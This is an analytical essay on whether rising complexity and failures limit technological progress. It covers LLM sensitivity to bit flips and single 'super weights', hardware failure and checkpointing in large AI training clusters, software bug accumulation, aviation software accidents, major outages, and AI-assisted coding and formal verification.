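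As bit flips become more frequent, language models can fail gradually or abruptly, depending on the task. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) gradually raised the rate of flips in models with one to eight billion weights. On mathematics problems, the models at first wrote fluently but reasoned badly. At higher rates they sometimes switched languages or stopped early, and eventually they produced nonsense. On programming tasks the change was abrupt, and every corrupted answer was nonsense once the rate passed one flip per billion bits. In a model with seven billion 16-bit weights, that rate is only about 112 flipped bits.

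Lanier complained that software breaks before it bends. These networks often degrade before they fail, which is an improvement, but their errors can be harder to notice than a crash. A fluent answer with a faulty argument may go undetected and spoil whatever depends on it.

How a computer stores the weights also seems to matter a great deal. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on a small language model, each flipping three bits in every 10,000, or roughly 200,000 bits. Most trials left the model close to normal, but 26 ended in catastrophic failure. The damage was probably limited because this model stored its weights as 8-bit whole numbers, where even the worst flip moves a weight by about half its possible range. In a common 16-bit format, a single flip can turn 0.5 into 32,768.

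Random damage can miss a weak point that a deliberate search would find. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing a single weight can destroy a model's ability to write, much as a small injury to the brainstem can kill a person. Apple's summary of the research, *The Super Weight*, describes the effect on Llama-7B, which has seven billion weights. Without its one "super weight", the model could not produce meaningful text, yet removing thousands of other unusually large weights barely mattered. The super weight normally creates a very strong signal that persists through the later layers and holds down the probability of common words such as "the". When it is removed, those words crowd out the meaningful ones.

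Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the collapse in five models whose super weights were already known. They then deleted the largest weights in five other models and saw no measurable effect. Those models may still have a critical weight elsewhere, because size alone does not identify one.

The design of the network probably makes a difference. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", which sends each piece of text through only a few of the model's many subnetworks. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) found super weights in only one of several such models he checked, from the Qwen3 family. He suggests that training which spreads the work evenly among experts keeps any single weight from becoming indispensable, though he hasn't tested this. Such a model can still depend heavily on a few experts. According to *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large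 Language Models*, removing just three of the 6,144 experts in a Qwen3 model makes it write repetitive and uninformative text.

Networks can also recover from damage. In *Superweight Surgery*, an independent researcher deleted a super weight from a model with about a billion weights, which then placed Tokyo "in the ocean". Brief training on a laptop, limited to one row of weights, undid about 93 per cent of the damage, and the model again placed Tokyo in Japan. The repair spread the work over many weights in the row instead of restoring the lost one, much as a stroke patient may recover by using other parts of the brain. But the researcher trained the damaged model to imitate an intact copy, and anyone with such a copy could have put the missing weight back.

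Kurzweil was therefore largely right that learned systems can be complex without being brittle in the way written code is, but he underestimated how heavily they can still depend on a few parts. Learning also creates a kind of fault that can't simply be deleted like a faulty line of code, because it may be spread over millions of weights, as useful knowledge is. The programs that train and run the network are still ordinary software and can have ordinary bugs, such as the compiler bug at Anthropic.

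### Deaths, generations and identical copies

Evolution relies on deaths to keep organisms reliable. In Eigen's formula, the best genome survives because its rivals leave fewer descendants, and for most of human history nearly half of all children died before adulthood. Evolution is also slow, since testing a change means waiting for the next generation. When Lanier complained about this slowness, Kurzweil pointed out that evolution accelerates. The main body plans of animals took tens of millions of years to appear, but *Homo sapiens* took only hundreds of thousands. However, the speed at which new forms appear doesn't measure their reliability. A better reply to Bach is that engineers, unlike evolution, can test a change before releasing it and keep a backup of the old version.

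Copies of a program share the same bugs, so they can all fail in the same way. Most living populations are varied enough to avoid this weakness, but banana plantations are an exception because growers propagate the plants from cuttings, which makes them nearly identical. In the first half of the twentieth century, a fungus spread through the plantations of the Gros Michel, then the main export variety, and growers eventually had to abandon the variety. Copies of a program are even more alike than those plants. A vote among the copies can correct a randomly flipped bit but not a bug that they all contain. Even AI models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

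Unlike banana growers, a software developer who understands a fault can repair a million copies within hours. Shared software faults are therefore most dangerous when nobody notices them, or when they do lasting harm before anyone can respond. The update system that delivers repairs can also deliver a bad one to every copy at once.

Living things thus refute Bach's claim that complexity will inevitably crush reliability, but they reveal little about how fast engineers can make machines more reliable. From base pairing alone through mismatch repair, the error rate in copying DNA falls by a factor of 100 million, or between 26 and 27 halvings. Early life may have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve this improvement. If the number of steps a machine had to get right doubled every year, engineers would have to match the whole improvement in about 27 years just to keep the machine's failure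 rate from rising.

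## Whether hardware breakdowns outgrow the means of coping with them

Computer hardware tests the glitch objection much faster than evolution does. The largest machines for training AI models have grown from about 1,000 processors to about 100,000 in a few years, and their operators have published failure rates. These machines split the training of one model among graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips, which exchange results at every step, so in the usual arrangement one failed chip stops all the others.

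### When every chip has to work

Suppose that each chip runs for an average time *m* between failures and that *N* chips fail independently. *Optimal Checkpointing Period*, a 2013 paper on supercomputers, gives the mean time between failures of a job that needs all of them:

*M* = *m*/*N*

If each chip fails once in five years, a job on 1,000 chips fails about every 44 hours, and a job on 100,000 fails about every 26 minutes. The critics are right, at least, that bigger machines fail more often.

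*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its Llama 3 model, gives the best-known figures. In 54 days on 16,384 processors, the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, and the other 419 were unexpected. An unexpected interruption came about every 3.1 hours, which is equivalent to one per processor every 5.8 years. The processors themselves failed less often than that, because the 419 include software bugs and network faults.

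Two published figures for this run need correcting. Faulty processors caused 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions, or 35 per cent, not the 30 per cent in Meta's table. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that rate counts all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones. Meta attributed about 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to hardware, which works out to about one hardware failure every four hours.

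Even so, Meta spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training. It therefore lost less than 130 hours, an average of at most 17 minutes per interruption. Its staff had to do significant manual work only three times.

Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, checked the rule on two of Meta's research clusters, with 24,000 processors in all. Over 11 months, the time between failures fell roughly in proportion to the number of processors, most consistently for jobs on 32 or more. The larger cluster had 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers a day, with eight processors in each server. From this they projected a failure every 1.8 hours on 16,384 processors and every 14 minutes on 131,072. (Their figure of 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 processors does not fit, since the same rate implies about 29 hours.)

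The rule treats *m* as fixed, but engineers can change it. The failure rate in the larger cluster varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 per 1,000 servers a day as bugs appeared and engineers fixed them. A few servers also caused a disproportionate share of failures. After Kokolis and colleagues found 40 of these "lemons" and took them out of use, the share of large jobs that failed dropped from 14 per cent to 4 per cent.

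*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger Meta job on about 32,000 processors, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. An older, smaller case is Meta's OPT-175B model, whose training stopped more than 40 times in two weeks, according to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). The remaining figures in the table are calculated assuming eight processors per server.

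| Training job | Processors | Time between interruptions | Time per processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | about 8 hours | about 1 year |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 5.8 years |
| Meta's later job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 9.5 years |
| Meta's figure for a larger job | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 3.4 years |

From OPT-175B to the later 32,000-processor job, the number of processors rose about 32-fold, but interruptions became only about three times as frequent. The last row gives a failure every 18 minutes among 100,000 processors, but at the 32,000-processor job's rate there would be one about every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues do not explain the difference, although the older research cluster's rate implies almost exactly 18 minutes.

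### How often to save

Engineers limit the work lost to hardware failures by checkpointing, which means regularly saving the whole state of the job. After a failure, they reload the last save and repeat only the work done since then. Saving more often puts less work at risk but takes more time.

If each save takes a time *d* and the job saves once every *T*, saving uses a share *d*/*T* of the time. A failure strikes, on average, halfway between two saves, so it destroys *T*/2 of work once every *M*. The total share lost is

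*d*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

The loss is smallest when the two parts are equal, as *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) explains. This happens when *T* = √(2*dM*), and the share lost is then √(2*d*/*M*). The table applies the formula to a 30-second save at Llama 3's failure rate, then to a machine with ten times as many processors. The last row adds a ten-minute restart after each failure, which the formula omits.

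| | 16,384 processors | 163,840 processors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time between failures | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes |
| Best time between saves | 14 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Share lost to saving and repeated work | 7 per cent | 23 per cent |
| Further share lost to restarts | 5 per cent | 54 per cent |

The share of computing time lost to saving and repeating work grows only with the square root of the number of processors, so a machine with ten times as many processors loses about three times as large a share. The share lost to restarts grows in direct proportion to the number of processors, and on the larger machine it is more than twice as large as all the other losses combined.

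The formula is also only an approximation. *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) cautions that it requires *M* to be much longer than *d* and treats both as constant. The formula also assumes that failures are detected immediately. In *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024) show that if errors take a long time to detect, the interval between saves should be at least as long as the detection time, because otherwise the latest save may already contain the error.

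### Faster saves, spare machines and partial restarts

The time spent saving is easier to reduce. Wan and colleagues, at the Chinese company ByteDance, cut the pause for each save from 7–13 seconds to 0.01–0.04 seconds. Their system copies the data in the background, using network capacity that training leaves idle. With a pause of 0.04 seconds and a save every 20 seconds, the larger machine in the table would lose about 1 per cent of its time to saving and repeated work, instead of 23 per cent.

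Restarts are a harder problem because they can limit how many processors a job can use effectively. At Llama 3's interruption rate, a job of any size does about 50,700 processor-hours of work between interruptions. If each interruption stops the whole job for ten minutes, fewer than six of these stretches fit into an hour, so the job can never do the work of more than about 304,000 processors, however many it has. This limit is much like the "Complexity Barrier" that Bach predicted, but engineers can raise it by shortening restarts. With 30-second restarts, it is about six million processors.

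Restarts tend to take longer on larger machines. Salpekar and colleagues found that connecting 16,000 processors took 17 seconds, while connecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds. A complete restart at the larger size took up to ten minutes. At that rate, a failure every 18 minutes would leave only 44 per cent of the time for training, and a failure every 50 minutes would leave 80 per cent.

Spare machines save the time it takes to find replacements. For a job on 1,024 machines, ByteDance keeps four tested spares ready to start. In its trials, this made recovery about 11 times as fast as sending the whole job back to the queue.

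Google builds spare capacity into its Ironwood computer, which has 9,216 chips in 144 blocks. Optical switches can link any set of healthy blocks, according to Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*. The chips depend on 2,304 host computers. Even if each host worked 99.9 per cent of the time, all of them would be working at once only about 10 per cent of the time. Vasudev and Pichika (2026), in *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs*, expect at least 130 blocks to be fully healthy for 95 per cent of a month. A customer who plans around 130 blocks leaves a tenth of the machine out of the main job, although the remaining blocks can run smaller jobs. Figures for useful training time do not account for this reserved capacity.

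Recovery is faster when a failure doesn't stop the whole training job. *MoFa* (2025), a model of training performance, puts the average recovery at 141 seconds when only the affected processes restart and 307 seconds when the whole job does. Hardware failures interrupted the training of Google's Gemini 2.5 several times an hour. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the system continued without the affected block of chips, losing tens of seconds each time instead of ten minutes or more.

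Meta's version divides the processors into groups, each with a complete copy of the model. When one group fails, the others continue, and the repaired group copies the current state from a healthy one. Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 98,000 processors in 12 groups. They calculate that each failure would stop the job completely for three minutes and leave it running with 11 groups for another seven, which would raise useful time from 44 per cent to 80. (Their formula misprints 11/12 as 11/18, but the result is right.) In the test, the stalls added up to nearly five minutes. The three-minute figure assumes that two later fixes work as expected.

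Making the groups more independent could help on much larger machines. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team lets groups train at their own pace and merge their results in the background. The team simulated machines far larger than any it used and assumed that each chip fails once a year, almost six times as often as Llama 3's rate implies. The table gives the share of machine time spent on useful work.

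| Chips | Whole job stops | Job continues with fewer chips | 16 independent groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72 per cent | 88 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 600,000 | 38 per cent | 69 per cent | 96 per cent |
| 2.4 million | 18 per cent | 40 per cent | 86 per cent |

With 16 times as many chips, the simplest design does only four times as much useful work, while the independent groups do about 14 times as much. In smaller real experiments, the resulting models performed about as well as those trained in the usual way. *SPARe* (2026) instead combines regular saves with deliberately repeated work. In a simulation of 600,000 processors, it improved training time by 40 to 50 per cent compared with saving alone or saving with full duplicates.

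### Chips that miscalculate silently

All these methods depend on knowing that something has failed. In silent data corruption, a chip computes a wrong result without signalling an error. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) lists manufacturing defects, design bugs and temporary disturbances among the causes, and reports that Meta, Google and Alibaba still find such chips in service despite extensive testing. A hidden defect may cause errors only at certain temperatures or with certain data, whereas the Pentium flaw caused the same errors in every affected chip.

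One such chip can spoil the work of thousands, because the chips combine their results at every step. The damage is sometimes obvious, as when the model's error suddenly jumps. But Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) note in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that it can also look like harmless numerical noise. In the experiments in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), the error stayed about the same while the model's weights drifted from their correct values.

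Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected interruptions in Llama 3's training to silent corruption. In the later job on 32,000 processors, silent corruption or related numerical faults caused 37 of 678 interruptions. The rate of these interruptions per server per day more than doubled, although the overall rate fell by about 40 per cent. Better detection may explain some of the rise.

These faults also take much longer to trace than a dead chip. Meta's engineers traced the 37 interruptions to seven servers, after investigations that lasted from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million. ByteDance needed over eight hours of testing to find one set of faulty machines, and the chip maker's diagnostic tool caught only 70 per cent of such faults.

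Google has made the search for faulty chips much faster. During the Gemini 2.5 run, its system immediately repeated any step with suspicious results and compared the two versions, which takes far less computation than a majority vote on every step. It repeated about 0.25 per cent of steps and found real corruption in 6 per cent of those, or about one in 6,700 of all steps. The system usually identified the faulty chip within minutes, whereas in earlier large runs the search could take many hours.

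A check triggered by suspicious results misses corruption that looks normal, so Ironwood chips also repeat a random sample of their calculations during idle moments, which does not slow training. Jouppi and colleagues report that this method has found defective units that every other test had missed.

Software protection can also add little running time. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept training close to normal by guarding the most vulnerable calculations, which added between 1.65 and 6.76 per cent to the running time. They used models with about a billion weights or fewer, so the added time could differ for the largest models. Silent corruption is the hardest hardware loss to measure because nobody can count the errors that escape every check.

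### Whether losses have risen with scale

The share of useful training time has not fallen steadily as machines have grown; at the sizes reported here, the means of coping with failures improved faster than the machines grew. The 2024 survey describes an early run that lost 56 per cent of its time to failures. Llama 3's training run lost less than 10 per cent on 16,384 processors, and Meta's later job lost 3 to 5 per cent on twice as many. ByteDance lost about 3 per cent over three months on 9,600 processors.

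By Google's figures, useful time fell modestly, from 97 per cent for Gemini 1.0 to 93 per cent for the larger Gemini 2.5 run. In the growth equation, this fall gives a *b* of about 0.06 if capability only doubled between the two models, and less if it rose further. A *b* that small would hardly slow growth. However, the 93 per cent slightly overstates useful time, because about 4.5 per cent of the steps the chips computed were repeats made while engineers debugged the model.

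Companies may also prefer to publish their better runs, and they define useful time in different ways. When *FailBench* appeared in October 2026, no published study had compared the main recovery methods across different training designs on the same machines. The percentages also leave out the salaries of the engineers who keep lost time low.

At 100,000 processors the losses rise sharply, to between 20 and 56 per cent by Meta's estimates. But a machine of that size would still do the work of 44,000 to 80,000 perfectly reliable processors, compared with about 31,000 for the 32,000-processor job. Failures on that scale make progress more expensive but don't stop it. They also give engineers a strong reason to abandon whole-job restarts, as Google and Meta have begun to do.

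## Whether bugs accumulate faster than they can be found and fixed

Engineers can replace a failed chip with a spare, but a spare copy of a program has the same bugs as the original. Software becomes reliable only if people find and fix its bugs faster than new ones appear. Ray and Kurzweil both made claims about this that later events have tested.

### Two billion lines

Ray had doubted that people could manage software with hundreds of millions of lines of code. By January 2015, Google kept about two billion lines in a single repository, according to Potvin and Levenberg's *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (2016). More than 25,000 developers worked on it. In 2014, they and their tools changed about 15 million lines a week, roughly the size of the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system) at the time.

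Google checks every code change before it enters the repository. Programs test and analyse the change, another developer reviews it, and an owner of that part of the code approves it. After almost every change, its systems rebuild whatever depends on the changed code, and can automatically undo a change that causes widespread breakage.

Much of this work is now automated. On a typical workday, Google's developers made 16,000 changes and automated systems made another 24,000. Until 2012, people had made most of the changes. This means of coping grew along with the code, contrary to the fourth premise of the glitch argument. It was harder to add reviewers. One of Google's tools splits a large clean-up into many small changes and sends each to a reviewer. It produced so many changes that in 2013 the company began to vet large clean-ups before they started.

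Ray could answer that the repository holds many separate programs, so nobody has to make two billion lines work together. The Linux kernel, a single program, passed 40 million lines only in early 2025, which is still within the range Ray knew. Kurzweil also warned that line counts measure complexity poorly, because a program can be full of useless code. Ray was wrong that nobody could manage so much software, but engineers managed it largely by dividing the code into parts that people can understand separately.

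### Software that flies aircraft

Kurzweil said that critical systems almost never malfunction, and in 2005 he knew of no air crash caused by automated landing software. A 2009 crash near Amsterdam came close to being an example.

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam Schiphol Airport on autopilot with 135 people aboard. It had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, and the left one read −8 feet. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the altimeter system accepted this reading as valid, so the autothrottle, which controls the engines, never switched to the right-hand altimeter. It cut the thrust to idle, as it normally does below 27 feet, just before landing. The autopilot was using the correct altimeter and kept raising the nose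 to hold the aircraft on its path. The aircraft slowed until it stalled and crashed, killing nine people.

The board blamed people as well as equipment. The pilots failed to notice their falling speed, continued an approach that their airline's rules required them to abandon, and responded incorrectly to the stall warning. Air traffic controllers had brought the aircraft in from above the usual path, which at first hid the loss of thrust.

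Boeing had reviewed two similar incidents in 2004 and concluded that pilots would have enough warning to intervene. It receives about 400,000 reports of technical problems a year, and very few concerned this fault. Pilots had not reported two comparable incidents that occurred shortly before the crash, because the trouble did not recur on the ground. A manufacturer can hardly judge how urgent a fault is if most of the people who encounter it don't report it.

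A false sensor reading also set off both crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had a program called MCAS, which pushes the nose down when a sensor indicates that the wings are meeting the air at too steep an angle. In October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Its replacement sensor read about 21 degrees too high, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. The manuals and training did not mention MCAS, and the pilots had no procedure for a false reading. The aircraft could have warned them that its two sensors disagreed only if the airline had bought an optional indicator.

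The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors, but its MCAS flight-control software relied on only one. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) lists this among the nine contributing factors in the Indonesian report. Less than five months after the Lion Air crash, a similar malfunction killed 157 people in Ethiopia, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that MCAS wrongly pushed the nose down four times on that flight. American regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months.

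The MAX had made roughly half a million flights by then, so its rate was about four fatal accidents per million flights. That is worse than the rate for the early jets in the table, which comes from Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026). The table's rates are ten-year averages ending in the early 1980s for the first generation, the late 2000s for the second, and 2025 for the other two.

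| Generation of jet | In service from | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| Early jets | 1952 | 2.45 |
| Better autopilots | 1964 | 1.11 |
| Electronic displays and navigation computers | 1980 | 0.14 |
| Fly-by-wire | 1988 | 0.04 |

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's movements into commands to the control surfaces, and software keeps the aircraft within safe limits. Airbus' *Accident Rates* credits this software with helping to cut fatal loss-of-control accidents by 91 per cent between the third and fourth generations of aircraft. Airbus has an interest in the comparison, since its aircraft make 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights. Training, regulation and airports also improved over the same decades. The comparison leaves out the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified the cause.

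IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts that crash and includes propeller aircraft, but still reports an improvement from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Airliners have come to depend on much more software while crashing less often. Kurzweil was right about critical software as a whole, but a single badly designed program could still make a new aircraft more dangerous than one from the 1960s.

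### How many fixes it takes

Fixing one bug can introduce another. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, estimated in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that a fix has a 20 to 50 per cent chance of doing so.

Suppose a program has *N* bugs and each fix adds *r* new ones on average. The first *N* fixes add *rN* bugs, fixing those adds *r*²*N*, and so on. The total number of fixes is

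*N* + *rN* + *r*²*N* + … = *N*/(1 − *r*)

| New bugs per fix (*r*) | Fixes needed for 100 bugs |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 |
| 1 | the work never ends |

Debugging has the same threshold as Good's loop, but developers need to stay below it, so each fix must introduce fewer than one new bug on average (*r* < 1). At Brooks's estimates, debugging takes longer but remains manageable. For a program that starts with 100 bugs, raising *r* from 0.2 to 0.25 adds only eight or nine fixes, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 1,000.

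Most programs also gain features while developers repair them. Suppose this new work adds 100 bugs a week, and each fix introduces an average of *r* new bugs. To keep up, the team has to make 125 fixes a week when *r* is 0.2, and 1,000 when *r* is 0.9. A team that can make 500 fixes a week would keep up when *r* is 0.2 but fall further behind every week when it is 0.9.

The critics' case is strongest if *r* rises as a program ages. Brooks described a study by Laszlo Belady and Meir Lehman of successive releases of a large operating system. The number of modules grew linearly, but the number that each release affected grew exponentially. Belady and Lehman concluded that repairs gradually destroy a program's structure, which makes the next repair harder. Brooks thought that every such program would eventually need to be redesigned from scratch.

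Testing lowers *r*. If *r* is 0.9 but tests catch four fifths of the new bugs before release, only 0.18 new bugs per fix get through, and 100 bugs need about 122 released fixes. The developers still have to redo the fixes that fail the tests, but they can fix all the bugs. Google's automatic undo similarly removes faulty changes after they have entered the repository.

Counting bugs can also exaggerate the danger, because most bugs hardly ever cause a failure. In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM reported that about a third of the faults in the company's large products would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. For a single user, fixing such a fault is hardly worth the risk of adding a more troublesome one. But if the program runs on 10,000 machines, the same fault would cause a failure about twice a year. Wider use therefore makes these failures more frequent, but it also gives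 developers more chances to find the faults.

### What testing cannot show

Testing is a poor way to prove that failures are very rare. Written in terms of the average number of failures per hour, *λ*, the reliability formula becomes *e*^(−*λT*) for a run of *T* hours. It falls to 5 per cent when *λT* is about 3. A test of *T* hours with no failures therefore supports, at 95 per cent confidence, only the claim that the failure rate is below about

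3/*T*

Aviation regulators want an aircraft system to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years with one aircraft and 340 years with a thousand. Any change to the software would, strictly speaking, restart the test. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in 1993, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published a similar one the same year.

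Even long service in the air provides too little evidence to establish very low failure rates. Fly-by-wire jets had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025, according to Airbus. If the average flight lasts two hours, that is almost 600 million hours. If a particular kind of failure had never happened in that time, the record would only support the claim that its rate is below about one in 200 million hours, and the record combines many different designs.

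Regulators therefore also examine how engineers designed and checked the software. The value of this examination depends on the engineers' assumptions being right. Boeing's assessment of MCAS included assumptions about how quickly pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction, and KNKT examined these at length.

The rule is much less of an obstacle to ordinary progress. If each failure makes a research computer lose a full day of work, its operators need fewer than one failure per 1,000 hours to keep the loss below 2.4 per cent. They can demonstrate that rate with 3,000 hours of testing. A thousand copies could finish the testing in three hours if together they met conditions as varied as a single copy would meet over 3,000 hours. The critics are right that nobody can test software to near perfection, but growth needs that only if a single failure could do lasting damage or stop a large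 part of the field at once.

### When one update stops millions of machines

Recent correlated failures give some idea of how much a single software fault can stop. They involved CrowdStrike, which sells security software; Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing over the internet; and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites.

| Outage | Cause | Reach | Recovery |
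|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | Faulty update | About 8.5 million Windows computers | Update withdrawn after 78 minutes, 97 per cent of machines back within a week |
| Amazon Web Services, 20 October 2025 | Clash between two automated processes | Services that relied on its Virginia data centres, including Snapchat and Signal | Original fault fixed in about three hours, full recovery in about 15 |
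| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Oversized file | Many websites, including X and ChatGPT | Most traffic restored in about three hours, full recovery in about six |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | Change made to protect against a security flaw | About 28 per cent of its web traffic | 25 minutes |

CrowdStrike's update made its software try to read a 21st value from a list of 20, which crashed Windows. The company had a program for checking such updates, but a bug in that program let this one through. CrowdStrike then sent the update to all its customers at once. Withdrawing it did not help machines that had already crashed. Many could not start properly, and technicians had to repair them one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

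At Amazon, the fault was in automation meant to keep the service running. A slow process overwrote a new set of network addresses with an old one. Another process then deleted the old set, which left the address record of an important database empty. The automation could not repair the record, so engineers had to do it by hand. Other Amazon services that depended on the database took many more hours to recover.

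Cloudflare's second outage is a clear case of Brooks's problem. The company was changing its systems to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw, and the change exposed an old bug in its own code.

None of these failures came close to slowing technological growth. If every computer in the world stopped for 15 hours once a year, they would lose less than 0.2 per cent of the year, and a full week's stoppage would take 1.9 per cent. The true loss is higher because recovery also takes time, as Delta found. Suppliers can limit the damage by releasing an update to a few machines first, which would have confined CrowdStrike's fault to those machines. CrowdStrike has since adopted this practice.

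To slow growth substantially, a correlated failure would have to last for months or destroy things that are hard to replace. Software faults that corrupt backups or damage physical equipment could do this.

### AI that writes bugs and finds them

AI writes code much faster than people can and also searches code for faults, so it affects both how fast bugs are added and how fast they are found. In 2021, Hammond Pearce and colleagues at New York University gave GitHub's Copilot, an AI programming assistant, tasks in which security mistakes were likely. About 40 per cent of the 1,689 programs it produced had security weaknesses. The security company Veracode tested more than 100 language models in 2025 and found weaknesses in 45 per cent of their answers. Newer and larger models wrote working code more often, but their code was not noticeably more secure.

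Both tests used tasks chosen to invite mistakes, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary code. CodeRabbit, which sells an automated code reviewer, compared 470 real changes to public projects in December 2025. It found about 10.8 problems per change written with AI, 1.7 times the 6.5 per change written by people. The company profits when people worry about such problems, and today's models are much better than those it studied.

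These figures would still matter if they held, because AI also increases the amount of code. If a team makes twice as many changes and each has 1.7 times as many problems, the team has 3.4 times as many problems to deal with. Whether bugs pile up then depends on whether AI speeds up finding and fixing them by a larger factor.

By 2025 there was already encouraging evidence that AI could find and fix bugs. At the final of a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, AI systems searched 54 million lines of code with no human help. They found 54 of the faults that the organisers had planted, or 86 per cent, and repaired 43. They also found 18 faults that were already in the code. Each task cost about $152 on average, far less than hiring a security expert for several days.

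A bug report is useful only if someone can tell whether it is right. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data. In 2025, a researcher using AI tools sent him a list of possible bugs that led to about 50 fixes. But other people sent so many worthless AI-written reports that he stopped paying rewards for bug reports at the end of January 2026. As with Google's clean-ups, there were too few people to check the results. AI removes much of that work when it tests its own reports, for example by finding an input that crashes the program.

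AI may help most with the ageing programs that worried Brooks and Lanier, because it makes rewriting them from scratch practical. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude converted Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub used AI to rebuild the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months. The new version has more than 800,000 lines.

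Lanier thought that old code was nearly impossible to replace, and these projects are strong evidence against that view. They are weaker evidence about bugs, because speed and size do not measure how often the new programs fail. A rewritten program is also easier to check than a new one, since developers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. This comparison catches mistakes introduced during the rewrite, but it can also preserve bugs from the original program.

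Both projects chose Rust, a language that prevents many errors in how programs use memory. Such errors made up 76 per cent of the security flaws in Google's Android system in 2019 and 24 per cent in 2024, after Google began writing much of its new code in Rust and similar languages. A better language lowers the number of bugs in every later change, but it cannot prevent every failure. The software that failed at Cloudflare in November 2025 was also written in Rust, and it stopped because its programmers had assumed that a file would never exceed a fixed size.

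### A small checker for a capable system

Bach's endless series of debuggers assumes that checking a program takes more ability than writing it, but for many problems checking takes less. The mathematician Pierre de Fermat believed that 4,294,967,297 was prime. Almost a century later, Leonhard Euler found that it equals 641 × 6,700,417. Finding those factors took a great mathematician, but a schoolchild can check them with one multiplication.

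Formal verification applies this idea to software. Developers first write a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the program should do. A person or an AI system then writes a proof that the program meets the specification for every possible input. A program called a proof checker checks that each step of the proof follows from earlier steps by one of a short list of rules, regardless of how the proof was found.

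The checker can be very small. HOL Light, which mathematicians have used for some very long proofs, relies on a core of about 400 lines of code. If a far more capable AI system makes a mistake in a proof, the checker rejects the proof, which wastes the AI's work but keeps the bug from getting through. The checker could have bugs too, and users have found a few in HOL Light over the years. But people can read 400 lines closely and run the same proof through a second checker written by somebody else. Bach's series therefore ends after one step, with a program much simpler than the one it checks.

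A proof also avoids the 3/*T* limit. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible input pairs. Testing a billion pairs a second would take about 10²² years, but a single proof covers them all.

Verified software has done well in practice. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested C compilers on millions of random programs and reported more than 325 bugs to the compilers' developers. Every compiler they tried sometimes produced wrong code without warning, including CompCert, most of which was formally verified. CompCert's bugs were all in its unverified parts. After six years of computing time, the researchers had found no wrong-code bugs in the verified part.

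The main drawback of formal verification used to be the labor it required. In 2009, a team in Australia completed a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. Ordinary testing had found 16 bugs in its code, and work on the proof revealed another 144. But the proof was about 200,000 lines long for a program of 8,700 lines, and it took about 20 person-years. At that rate, verifying Google's two billion lines would have occupied its 25,000 developers for more than 180 years. AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs, which should make verification practical for many more programs.

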